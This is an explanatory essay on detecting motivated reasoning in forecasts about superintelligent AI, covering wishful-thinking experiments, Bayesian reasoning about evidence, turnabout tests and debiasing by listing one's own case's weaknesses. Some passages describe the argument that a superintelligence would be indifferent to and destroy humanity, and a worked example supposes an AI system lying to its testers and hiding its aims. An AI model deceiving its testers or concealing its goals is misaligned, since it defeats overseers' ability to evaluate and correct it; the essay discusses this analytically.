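# Methods for catching motivated reasoning in predictions about superintelligent behavior

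## What motivated reasoning is and why predictions about superintelligence invite it

Motivated reasoning is handling evidence in a way that favors a conclusion one wants to reach for reasons other than its truth. Psychologists have studied it in voters, smokers, sports fans and students. It matters for predictions about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, because many of the people who make those predictions have a stake in the answer, and no superintelligence yet exists to test their predictions against. Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error in judgment. Such procedures include writing down the case against one's own view, working with an opponent and scoring dated forecasts. Choosing among them requires knowing which error one is trying to fix, and motivated reasoning is easy to confuse with overconfidence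 or a plain mistake.

### How a wish gets into an argument

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning. She distinguishes accuracy motives, which are wishes to reach the right answer, whatever it is, from directional motives, which are wishes to reach one particular answer.

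People with a directional motive try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They do not notice that they chose their materials with that conclusion in mind, or that on another day they might have justified the opposite. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. A motivated reasoner can therefore be entirely sincere, so asking people whether they are biased will reveal little.

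A wish can shape a conclusion in three ways. One is selective search, in which people look for evidence, in memory or in the world, mainly where they are likely to find support. Kunda and two colleagues led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. The first group recalled their own introverted behavior earlier and more quickly than the second.

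Selective scrutiny means accepting welcome evidence readily while searching unwelcome evidence for flaws. In another of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risk as serious. Men's ratings showed no such difference, although men presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine.

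Selective stopping means continuing an inquiry until the evidence favors the answer one wants, then ending it. Kunda credited this idea to Arie Kruglanski, who described reasoning as "freezing" at different points depending on the reasoner's goals. Kunda herself held the broader view that goals also change which beliefs and rules of inference people use.

The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others. In their review *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) judged biased evaluation of evidence the clearest and most studied case. The memory effect is small on average and uneven across studies. People prefer to read what agrees with them, but they also seek out opposing material to rebut it, so reading widely does not show that someone is free of motivated reasoning.

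Overconfidence and plain error differ from motivated reasoning because neither requires wanting a particular answer. A person who says 99% about things that happen 80% of the time is overconfident even if they don't care about any of them. Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a dissertation on how people judge AI progress, proposed that people have two separate faults. They underestimate exponential growth, and they reject implications they find unpleasant. The first fault is an arithmetic error. If a disease infects one person on day 1 and doubles daily, it has reached less than 1% of humanity on day 27 and everyone a week later, and even people with no stake in the answer guess this badly. A lesson on doubling might correct the first fault without changing the second.

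The same wrong prediction can come from motivated reasoning or from an honest mistake. In 1989 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, told an interviewer, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov had a large stake in the question, which could have biased him. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that he simply misjudged how a machine would play, expecting it to follow rules rigidly, without anything like intuition. They discuss the episode in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

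This difference affects which remedies work. Kunda found good evidence that people make fewer hasty errors when they expect to justify their judgments to others. This doesn't help if they know no better way to reason, or if they are told only after they have taken in the evidence. Kunda also suspected that people who want a particular conclusion might become more biased if they also want to be accurate, because they would work harder to justify that conclusion, but nobody had tested this properly in 1990. In later experiments reviewed by Hutmacher and colleagues, rewards and reminders to be accurate reduced motivated reasoning somewhat. Researchers still disagree about whether skilled reasoners are less prone to it or just better at rationalizing.

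### How strong is wishful thinking in forecasts?

Wishful thinking, the form of motivated reasoning most relevant to forecasts, is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. People often expect the outcome they prefer. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) pointed out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* that such figures do not show that the preference caused the expectation. What people knew about a candidate may have shaped both, or people may have come to prefer the candidate who seemed likely to win. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to control which outcome participants want.

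Krizan and Windschitl gathered experiments that tested whether wanting an outcome makes people more likely to predict it. Most used a deck of cards. Participants knew what share of the cards were marked, learned that drawing a marked card would win or lose them something, and then made a forecast. When they had to say outright which card would come up, the odds of their predicting a given outcome were 2.26 times higher if they wanted it (12 samples, 841 people). When they gave a probability or a confidence rating instead, the average effect was 0.01 standard deviations, which is essentially zero. For more realistic events, such as a darts contest between two teams, the average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, which is small and based on five samples whose results varied considerably.

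*The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (Bar-Hillel and Budescu, 1995) reported several of the null results. Participants looked at a two-colored grid or a jar of beads in two colors and estimated the chance of drawing a given color at random. They rated the draw no more probable when it would bring a gain than when it would bring a loss. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar later studied predictions about World Cup soccer, where one would expect strong wishful thinking. *Predicting World Cup Results* (2008) describes the design, in which people were promised money if a randomly chosen team won. A companion paper, *Wishful thinking in predicting world cup results* (2008), is subtitled "Still elusive".

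Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, objected that a five-dollar prize creates only a weak desire, so they studied people with strong ones. They asked fans of American professional football to predict the games each week through a 17-week season, paid them for accuracy and posted the results; 386 fans completed at least 14 weeks. In every week, the fans picked their favorite team to win at least 60% of the time, although those teams on average won exactly half their games. Adjusting for team strength and for how well fans knew the team only reduced the effect from 19 percentage points to 16. The fans' picks for their own teams tracked the results more closely as the season went on, which shows they got better at judging which games their teams could win, but their bias was as large after four months as after four weeks.

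Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, tested whether fans believe their own picks or are only being loyal. They offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. Among those predicting their own team's game, 81% picked their team when offered $5 and 76% when offered $50, a difference within the range of chance. The bias also held among the 313 participants whose answers to four follow-up questions indicated that their predictions were sincere. HealthDay (2015) reported on a study that also found this bias in professionals. The 32 ESPN reporters in it, each assigned to cover one team, were as a group too optimistic about how many games that team would win.

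These results conflict less than they appear to. The card experiments also found that people's wishes affect their outright predictions, which are mostly what the football researchers collected. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fans in Massey and colleagues' study were also biased when they predicted the margin of victory. Ambiguity probably explains much of the rest. Someone who knows that half the deck is marked already knows the odds, while a fan has to estimate them from injuries, form and luck. The fans' bias was greatest when bookmakers rated the match as even, and in those matches they picked their own team about 70% of the time.

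*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result with higher emotional stakes. Across five experiments, 1,714 people identified visual patterns, some of which could mean an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognizing the patterns linked to a shock or loss, and more so when the image was ambiguous. The effect disappeared when monetary gains replaced the threats.

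People's wishes reliably bias their yes-or-no forecasts on matters they care about. Wishes have almost no effect on the probabilities people state when the odds are known, and their effect in other cases has been poorly measured. None of the participants in these studies were forecasting anything like superintelligence, so applying the finding to it is an inference from the conditions that strengthen the bias.

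### A hopeful claim and a fearful one

Two predictions stand near opposite ends of the debate. The first, the benevolence claim, is that a mind much smarter than ours would see what is right and act on it. The best case for it assumes that moral questions have true answers which reasoning can find, that a far better reasoner would find more of them, and that a fully rational agent who sees that it ought to do something is thereby moved to do it. The philosopher David Chalmers set out a version of this argument in 2010, without endorsing it: if Kant was right that full rationality brings morality with it, an intelligence explosion should bring a morality explosion too. The young Eliezer Yudkowsky did believe the claim. In the late 1990s he expected a superintelligence to work out what was right, and he wanted to build one as fast as possible.

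Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the catastrophe claim, that a superintelligence built by present methods would almost certainly destroy humanity. A modern AI system's goals emerge as a complicated by-product of training rather than being written in by its developers. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result would be a new kind of entity with ends that nobody asked for, indifferent to people and likely to kill them as a side effect or as a means to its ends. The worry is that such a system would not care what its makers wanted, even though it would understand it, which directly contradicts the last premise in the case for benevolence.

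Yudkowsky and Soares also reject some bad arguments for their own conclusion, such as the claims that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work or that they will carry out an order without understanding that people wanted something different. One would hope for this from people who care about accuracy, but it does not settle whether they judge their remaining argument by the same standard.

### Who wants what

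The prediction that superintelligence will cause a catastrophe can be motivated, even though it is not wishful thinking in the ordinary sense, since hardly anyone wants humanity to die. A person can want to be right about a prediction, or want it to be widely believed, without wanting the event to happen. There are obvious motives on both sides of the debate.

AI companies earn more and face less regulation if customers and governments think their systems will stay safe. They may also gain from some alarm, since a technology that could end the world sounds valuable. Their researchers like the work and have trained for years to do it, and would find it uncomfortable to continue if they believed it was likely to kill everyone. Hope also inclines people who expect AI to cure diseases, including their own, to believe it will be safe.

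Campaign groups and safety institutes raise money from donors who think the danger is grave, so their staff would find it hard to announce that it isn't. People who have warned of disaster for twenty years have a reputation that depends on the warning, and perhaps a sense of their own importance that does too.

Loyalty to a community influences everyone's predictions. In circles where most people expect catastrophe, someone who doubts it risks losing friends and standing. In much of academic computer science in the late 2010s, by contrast, a researcher who talked about human extinction could expect to look odd.

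Fear of superintelligence may lead people to underestimate its danger as readily as to exaggerate it. Some frightened people surely do exaggerate danger, but in a study by Engelmann and colleagues, the prospect of a shock made participants less able to see the sign of it.

In public disputes about AI, accusations of bias are mostly about money, and both sides have answered them. Yudkowsky has said that a donor once gave him a large gift partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. A founder of Mechanize, a start-up that works to speed up AI, has replied that he was publicly skeptical of AI risk before he had a company to profit from, and that peers sway people more than money does. Both replies are reasonable but incomplete. Motives are hard to prove, and proving one would not make the claim false.

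### What these predictions lack

Forecasts are often less biased than other judgments, and Krizan and Windschitl suggested that this is partly because people know the outcome may prove them wrong. Predictions about superintelligence mostly lack this check. The football fans stayed biased even though they got an unambiguous result within days, 17 times. Someone who predicts how a superintelligence will behave may wait decades for a result, and if the catastrophe claim is true, nobody will be alive to acknowledge it.

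There is also no close precedent for a mind that surpasses humans in every area. People on each side of the debate therefore reason from a looser comparison, such as humans with other apes or educated people with their ancestors, and can choose whichever supports their view.

People also disagree on the terms. "Superintelligence", "present methods" and "what is right" can each be read in several ways. Kunda's review reports that people tend to rate themselves above average on vague traits such as sensitivity, and that the tendency shrinks when researchers make them use a specific definition. Similarly, a forecaster who has not said what would count as benevolent behavior can find it in almost any outcome.

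### Measuring a forecast against the truth

Where outcomes do arrive, two measures help. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If it rains on eight of the ten days for which a forecaster said 80%, those forecasts are well calibrated. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

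Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose a hopeful investor forecasts whether each of ten AI products will ship on time. The investor gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the five that do and 0.3 to each of the five that don't. The table compares these forecasts with two possible corrections.

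| Forecasts | Average forecast (true rate 0.5) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Every forecast lowered by 0.1: 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Every forecast replaced by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both corrections remove the optimistic bias. Lowering each forecast a little improves the score, but answering 0.5 to everything makes it five times worse. Those answers are perfectly calibrated, but they discard what the investor knew about which products were in trouble. Massey and colleagues give the example of an unbiased but useless forecaster in New Haven who predicts the city's average temperature, 50 °F, every day of the year.

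A method for catching motivated reasoning works only if it moves people's judgments away from what they wish to conclude and closer to the truth. Persuading every optimist and pessimist to say "fifty-fifty" would achieve the first but could easily fail at the second. For superintelligence, researchers can observe only the first today, so evidence on the second has to come from resolved forecasts on other topics.

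## Telling motivated reasoning from honest disagreement

A strong wish and a strong honest belief can lead to the same responses to evidence, so those responses alone can't show whether someone's reasoning is motivated, though people usually judge by them. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will be kind might dismiss a worrying study and praise a reassuring one, but so might someone who has no such hope and simply began confident that it will be kind. Researchers call this problem observational equivalence.

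### Why honest people distrust unwelcome evidence

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose an anonymous insider at an AI company says that some claim, X, is false. There is a 50% chance that the insider is reliable and tells the truth. Otherwise the insider knows nothing and flips a coin to decide what to say.

Take a listener who gave X a probability of 90%. A reliable insider would deny X only if X were false, which this listener thought 10% likely, while a coin-flipper would deny it half the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, gives the listener's new probability that the insider is reliable:

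(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

For a listener who gave X only 10%, the 0.1 in the formula becomes 0.9 and the answer is 0.64.

| Probability of X before the denial | Probability that the insider is reliable, after it | Probability of X after it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 17% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 64% | 4% |

The listeners who began at 90% and 10% heard the same words and applied the same rule. Neither is biased, even though one now thinks the insider is probably guessing and the other thinks the insider is probably reliable.

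The listener in the middle row thinks X is a toss-up, so the insider's denial gives them no reason to revise their estimate of the insider's reliability. A reliable insider and a coin-flipper were equally likely to deny X. If this listener lowers the estimate to 17% because they want X to be true, that is motivated reasoning. But an observer who sees only the 17% cannot distinguish this listener from an honest one who started out 90% confident in X.

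The honest believer still has to become less confident in X. For every listener in the table, the denial cuts the odds of X to a third of their previous value, which lowers the believer's probability from 90% to 75%. People can therefore rate evidence harshly and still learn from it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, point out that the heavy coffee drinkers who doubted the article in Kunda's caffeine experiment still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially.

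People can update too little on new evidence without having a motive to. In experiments from the 1960s, people watched colored chips come out of a bag and judged which of two mixtures the bag held. They changed their minds in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule requires, although they had no reason to prefer one color. Hahn and Harris (2014) review this work in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* and argue more broadly that showing bias requires first saying what an unbiased answer would have been. For most real evidence about AI, nobody knows what the unbiased answer is.

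### Experiments that separate wishes from beliefs

One solution is to tell people exactly how reliable the evidence is. Tappin and colleagues asked 501 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true, and after each answer showed them the word TRUE or FALSE. Participants knew that this signal was right two times in three, so the researchers could calculate what each person ought to believe afterwards. They found little sign that more analytic thinkers interpreted the signals in their party's favor. Analytic thinkers ended up closer to the correct answer, both in this study and in a second one. That counts somewhat against the idea that clever people are merely better at rationalizing, although a one-word signal leaves very little room to rationalize.

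Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment that put every participant in the middle row of the table. Roughly 1,000 Americans answered questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime, refugees and climate change. For each question, they gave the median of their beliefs, which is the number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was above or below their number, and had to judge whether the message came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong.

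Someone who has just called "above" and "below" equally likely learns nothing about the source from hearing either. Thaler expresses this with an extra term in Bayes' rule:

log-odds of trusting the source = log-odds before the message + weight of the evidence + φ × appeal of the message

The appeal of the message is how much more the person would like it to be true than false. The number φ measures how susceptible the person is to motivated reasoning, and is zero for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Because the evidence has zero weight in this design, any systematic change in trust must come from the last term or from a misunderstanding of the task.

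Participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that didn't. Ratings on neutral topics were in between. The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics, and a second experiment a year later reproduced the main findings. This is good evidence that wishes distort judgment in ways that honest beliefs cannot explain. It also suggests that the distortion is moderate, since prior beliefs alone produced a 47-point gap in trust in the example of the insider.

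Another approach is to ask about something so new that people have no beliefs about it yet. The Cultural Cognition Project's "Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" explains that if the camps still split along the usual lines, prior opinions about that question cannot be the reason. An obscure technical finding about AI could work for a day or two, until people learn which side it is supposed to help. Even then, a split might only show that people trust their own side's experts.

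Thaler's method needs a question with a known answer, and people rarely meet evidence in the form "the truth is above your guess". Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that works with ordinary arguments. Their test relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order in which a person receives evidence doesn't affect their final belief. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. This holds even if one piece changes how a person should read another, provided the person has both by the end. But if a fact makes people want a particular conclusion, learning it early can bias how they read the evidence that follows, so their final belief can depend on when they learned it.

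In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered six state ballot propositions. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show a participant endorsements from either party. Each participant also read a short argument for or against the proposition, before or after seeing the endorsements.

People showed all the familiar signs of bias. They rated arguments that fitted their existing opinion about 10 points better on a 100-point scale, and their support for a proposition was about 12 percentage points higher when their own party endorsed it than when the other party did. Yet the endorsement had no more influence when people saw it first. The estimated order effect was slightly below zero, and the data ruled out an effect much larger than one point. People who sincerely think their party backs better policies would behave like this without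 any motivated reasoning. However, the propositions were fairly neutral, and the result may not carry over to issues people feel strongly about.

Little and Nunnari also describe a different test, by Lilley and Wheaton (2024), which compares how much people change their beliefs when they learn that a finding is true and when they only suppose it is. A finding should have the same implications in both cases, but people changed their beliefs less when the finding was real, especially if it was unfavorable.

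### What happens to people who have to argue a side

The results changed when Little and Nunnari gave people a side to defend. They had another 1,500 participants each write arguments about three propositions, randomly assigned them to argue for or against, and offered a bonus for persuasive arguments. Everyone read four pieces of information about each proposition, some after learning their side and others before.

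People arguing for a proposition ended up more willing to vote for it than people arguing against it. The gap was about 7 percentage points among those who learned their side late and nearly 12 among those who learned it first. Writing an argument may persuade its author, which could explain the 7 points but not the rest of the larger gap, because those who learned their side late also wrote arguments and saw the same kinds of information.

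The researchers also asked for opinions after each piece of information, and about half of the extra gap seems to have opened while people were still reading. They had not planned that analysis, so it is only suggestive. They also ran a planned test of whether people were more likely to remember facts that helped their side, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Assigning people to sides at random can show whether taking a side changes their opinions, which is hard to learn from observing people who chose their own side. Practicing lawyers overestimate their own side's chances, but they partly choose whom they represent and may prefer cases they already think are strong. Similarly, someone who works for an AI safety charity may have joined because they already believed the catastrophe claim, and someone at an AI company may have joined because they already doubted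 it. The match between job and opinion therefore does not show that the job changed the opinion. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test has to manipulate the motive itself.

Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied this bias in 391 law students. In groups of three, they held a mock Supreme Court hearing about insider trading, with one student representing the government, one representing the defendant and one acting as judge. Spamann then asked them who would win the real case. Half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the judges. In most academic terms, the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less.

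Researchers can draw a conclusion from this design without knowing the right answer. The two groups of advocates differed only by chance and faced the same question, so if their predictions differ systematically, at least one group must be wrong. This makes the design unusually suitable for studying predictions about superintelligence, because researchers don't have to wait for one to exist. They could randomly assign computer scientists to defend the benevolence claim or the catastrophe claim, then ask for their private probabilities and measure how much the assigned role affected their answers.

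In two of the terms, Spamann reminded a random half of the students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. Earlier experiments that Spamann reviews had more success by making people write down the weaknesses of their own case.

A wish may not be the cause of this effect. The law students gained nothing by predicting a win once the exercise was over, and some researchers prefer the term "role-induced bias" because the bias remains after the reason for it is gone. People who build a case may come to see its parts as fitting together, and this impression could persist without any wish. The cause matters less to someone judging a prediction than the size of the effect, which was 30 percentage points between people who had no previous connection to either side.

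Little and Nunnari suspect that politicians and activists who argue constantly are more prone to biased reading than ordinary voters. If so, the same might be true of people who argue about AI. Many of the best-known predictions about superintelligence come from people who write books, give interviews and debate opponents in public, and they know which side they will defend before they read a new paper.

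All of these designs can miss a motive that shaped a person's beliefs before the experiment. In a separate 2025 paper, Little showed that if a motive changes only a person's starting belief, and the person handles all later evidence correctly, almost no experiment can detect the motive. Hutmacher and colleagues note that it may be reasonable to examine a study more critically because it contradicts a well-founded opinion, but not if the opinion came from choosing agreeable sources. Little and Nunnari are somewhat reassured that people who start with different beliefs but respond correctly to evidence will eventually converge. However, this requires a steady supply of evidence, which is not available for predictions about superintelligence.

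### The turnabout test

Someone reading an essay about AI cannot run a randomized experiment on its author. The best substitute is the turnabout test, in which the reader considers whether the same evidence would have persuaded the author if it had pointed the other way.

Researchers often test for motivated reasoning by changing which side a piece of evidence favors and checking whether people judge it differently. In a 2013 study by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, people took a short reasoning test and then judged how valid it was. Kahan told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and told others that climate skeptics do. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid when told that those who accept climate change score higher, and participants on the right did the reverse. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined the results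 of many experiments on partisan bias and found a modest but robust average correlation of 0.245, with almost the same result for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Neither side of the argument about AI should assume that only the other would be biased.

But reversing the evidence also reverses how well it fits an honest belief, as Tappin and colleagues emphasize. The listener who gave X a 90% probability would rate the insider 17% likely to be reliable after a denial and 64% after an endorsement, and so would badly fail a simple turnabout test without being biased.

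*Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) improved the test by hiding the findings of politically relevant research from some participants and comparing their judgments of the research with those of participants who knew the findings. Hutmacher and colleagues report that both wishes and prior beliefs biased people's judgments in these four studies, which had 4,010 participants. Measuring wishes and beliefs separately doesn't fully disentangle them, since people may believe something because they want it, or want it because they believe it. But a reader can use the same method by judging how a study was done before looking at its results.

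The turnabout test also has some direct support as a remedy. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) gave people with strong views on capital punishment two studies with opposite findings. The researchers told some participants to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had supported the other side. These participants did not become more extreme in their views, while those told simply to be fair did. This shows that the question can reduce bias about a familiar political issue, but not that it makes forecasts more accurate.

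Probability theory provides a stricter check that honest people can pass whatever they believed beforehand. If one result of a test would raise the probability of a claim, the opposite result must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Suppose an AI system lies to its testers and a proponent of the catastrophe claim counts the lie as a sign of danger. The test is to ask what the proponent would have said if the system had been honest. One defensible answer is that honesty would have been only slightly reassuring, since a dangerous system might hide its aims. If a system would lie in 20% of such tests when the claim is true and in 5% when it is false, a proponent who starts at 50% should go up to 80% after a lie and down to 46% after an honest performance. So reacting more strongly to a lie than to honesty is not a sign of bias. A proponent fails the test if honest behavior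 would have left their estimate unchanged or if they would have called it proof of cunning.

Small reassurances also add up. With the same numbers, ten honest performances in a row would lower the proponent's estimate from 50% to 15%, provided the tests were independent. The proponent can reply that the tests are not independent, because a system able to hide its aims once would do so every time. That is a reasonable reply, but a proponent who makes it must also give much less weight to a long clean record, whether or not the system is honest, and say what kind of evidence would be reassuring.

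The same question applies to the claim that intelligence leads to goodness. A hopeful person may cite an AI model's humane advice as evidence. If the advice had been callous, would they have blamed the developers for training the model badly? If so, they should also consider that the developers trained it well, in which case the humane advice is weak evidence about the effects of intelligence. Someone who credits better reasoning for the abolition of slavery also has to count as counterevidence the atrocities that highly educated people have planned. They can't dismiss those atrocities by saying the planners weren't fully rational, because by that standard the abolitionists probably weren't either.

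The case for benevolence rests more on philosophical premises than on observations, but a reader can test these for motivated reasoning too, by imagining that they lead to an unwelcome conclusion. The premises are that moral truths exist, that a superintelligence would find them, and that it would act on them. The truth it finds might be that humans ought to make way for happier beings. Someone who accepted the three premises when the expected result was a kind machine should still accept them in this case. A person who now doubts them was probably attracted to the conclusion. That person could reply that no moral truth could be so unwelcome, but this is a further claim that needs its own defense.

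The turnabout test for the catastrophe claim starts from the premise that developers cannot choose or foresee the goals that training produces. A person who uses this premise against a confident prediction of kindness should be just as suspicious of a confident prediction of death. Proponents answer that a powerful enough system would be deadly with almost any goals, so they don't need to know which ones it will have. The test does not refute that answer, but it shows that proponents have to defend the claim that almost any goals would be deadly, and that uncertainty about goals is not enough to support it.

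### Two tests that are only advice

Julia Galef's selective-skeptic test, from *The Scout Mindset* (2021), applies the turnabout test to evidence that a person is about to reject. The person asks how credible the evidence would seem if it supported their own side. Galef describes reading a paper that contradicted the book's argument and quickly finding that its methods were poor. Galef then imagined the paper with the opposite conclusion and realized that it would have gone straight into the book. This prompted Galef to check the studies already chosen for the book, which ruled out most of them.

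As the story shows, the test can help someone notice a double standard, but they still have to decide whether they were too harsh on one study or too lenient with the others. Galef offers the test as practical advice. The 1984 experiment gives it some support because it used a very similar question, but it did not test Galef's version.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test, published in 2006, is meant to detect when people prefer the present state of things merely because it is the present state. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, we ask them whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they should explain why the current level is the best one. In Bostrom and Ord's main example, people who object to raising human intelligence rarely want to lower it.

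The test is meant for judgments about what is good, so it applies most directly to AI policy. Someone who thinks that both faster and slower AI development would be worse has to explain why the current speed is better than either. With some adaptation, the test can also expose a gap in a prediction. An optimist might say that today's AI is harmless because it is weak and that superintelligence will be harmless because it is wise. They need a reason to think no system in between will be strong enough to do great harm but not yet wise enough to refrain.

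Bostrom and Ord defended their test with philosophical argument, which can show that people should give an explanation but not that asking for one makes them less biased. They also accepted that the explanation might be good, since the current level can be best because people have adapted to it or because changing it would be disruptive.

### Accusing people of bias

Nearly everyone involved in AI has some stake in it, so each side can accuse the other of motivated reasoning. Critics can attribute safety researchers' alarm to their jobs and AI companies' calm to their profits, and both explanations would sound equally good in a debate about nuclear power or climate change. Because this kind of explanation fits both sides of so many debates, its plausibility is little reason to believe it in any particular one.

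In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan points out that an accusation of motivated reasoning is also circular without a specific account of how the motive affected the reasoning. The accuser claims that someone held a belief because it was useful to them, and the evidence is that the belief was useful. To avoid this, the accuser has to identify something the person did, such as leaving out studies that contradicted the belief. But that omission is enough to criticize the argument, and a theory about the author's motives adds little.

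Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that on moral matters people often know that they favor a belief beyond what the evidence supports, and think it right to do so. The earlier account held that people are unaware of their motivated reasoning. People on either side of the AI debate might knowingly reason this way. One person may feel that they owe it to future generations to assume the worst, and another may feel that it would be wrong to give up hope. Either may be a good reason to act in a certain way, but neither is evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

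Even a proven motive does not refute an argument. If a chip manufacturer publishes a valid argument that superintelligence will be safe, the company's financial interest in that conclusion does not make the argument invalid. A reader who rejects the argument because of that interest has not identified which premise is false.

Known stakes still justify closer checking. Spamann's students show how far even a brief, arbitrary role can move a prediction, and a career or a fortune gives people much stronger reasons to favor one answer. The stakes matter most when an author asks for trust. If an executive says that private tests were reassuring, or a campaigner says that insiders are terrified, the listener has no argument to examine and has to rely on the speaker's judgment, including about what to mention. When the author does give an argument, a reader can use the stakes to decide what to check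 first. The reader might ask which tests the executive's company ran but did not report, or how many of the campaigner's insiders were not terrified.

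## Writing down the case against your own prediction

The simplest way to check a prediction of one's own is to write down the best reasons it may be wrong. This takes no partner and no special data, so anyone can do it with a prediction about superintelligence. The procedure has three steps:

1. State the prediction precisely and give it a probability.
2. List the strongest reasons it may be wrong.
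3. Decide on a new probability in light of the list.

The first step makes it harder to quietly change the prediction after someone objects. The second counters selective search by making people look for evidence they would rather not find. The third is the vaguest, because the method has no rule for how much a good objection should change the estimate.

### Where the method comes from

Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested the idea in 1980 on general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People are usually overconfident when they pick an answer to such a question and say how likely it is to be right. When participants first listed reasons for and against both answers, their confidence matched their accuracy much better. In a second experiment, participants picked an answer and then wrote down one reason. A reason supporting their answer made no difference,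 but a reason against it reduced their overconfidence. The researchers concluded that people are overconfident partly because they neglect evidence against their answer.

These experiments tested overconfidence rather than motivated reasoning, because hardly anyone cares which answer to a quiz question is right. Lord, Lepper and Preston came closer to testing motivated reasoning in 1984, when they tried a strategy they called "consider the opposite" in an experiment on capital punishment. They also tested it on how people investigate a hunch, by having participants choose questions to find out whether a stranger had a certain type of personality. People tend to choose questions that invite a yes, and participants who considered the opposite did so less. In both experiments, the strategy worked better than an instruction to be fair.

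The method has also worked on forecasts that people cared about. In a 1985 study by Stephen Hoch, MBA students predicted how many job offers they would get and when. Considering reasons against their predictions made them less overconfident (cited in Stark and Milyavsky, 2019, *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*).

### Students playing litigants

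Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff report the most striking success in *Creating Convergence* (1997). They gave 98 MBA students the same 27-page file on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The students worked in 49 pairs. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Each student then guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and earned a reward for a close guess.

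The pairs had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and every five minutes of delay cost each student $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. If they failed to agree, the plaintiff got the judge's award of $30,560. The outcome counted toward the students' grades.

In 23 of the pairs, the students also read that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the ruling. They had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

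| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average number of five-minute rounds | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Among the students who made lists, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero, although with so few pairs the true gap could be as large as about $17,000. Partners still disagreed, but the defendant was now about as likely as the plaintiff to make the higher guess, so the guesses no longer leaned systematically toward each student's own side.

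Telling participants about the bias, which Babcock and colleagues had tried in earlier experiments, did not change their guesses or their settlements. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

There are two reasons for caution about the result. First, the full instructions, which Stark and Milyavsky reprint, also told students that plaintiffs' answers in this case were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. A student could have used that figure to adjust a guess without thinking about any weakness. This is less likely because warnings alone failed, but the experiment did not test the list without the warning. Second, the researchers reported how far apart the two sides were, not how close either came to $30,560, so the result does not show that the guesses became more accurate.

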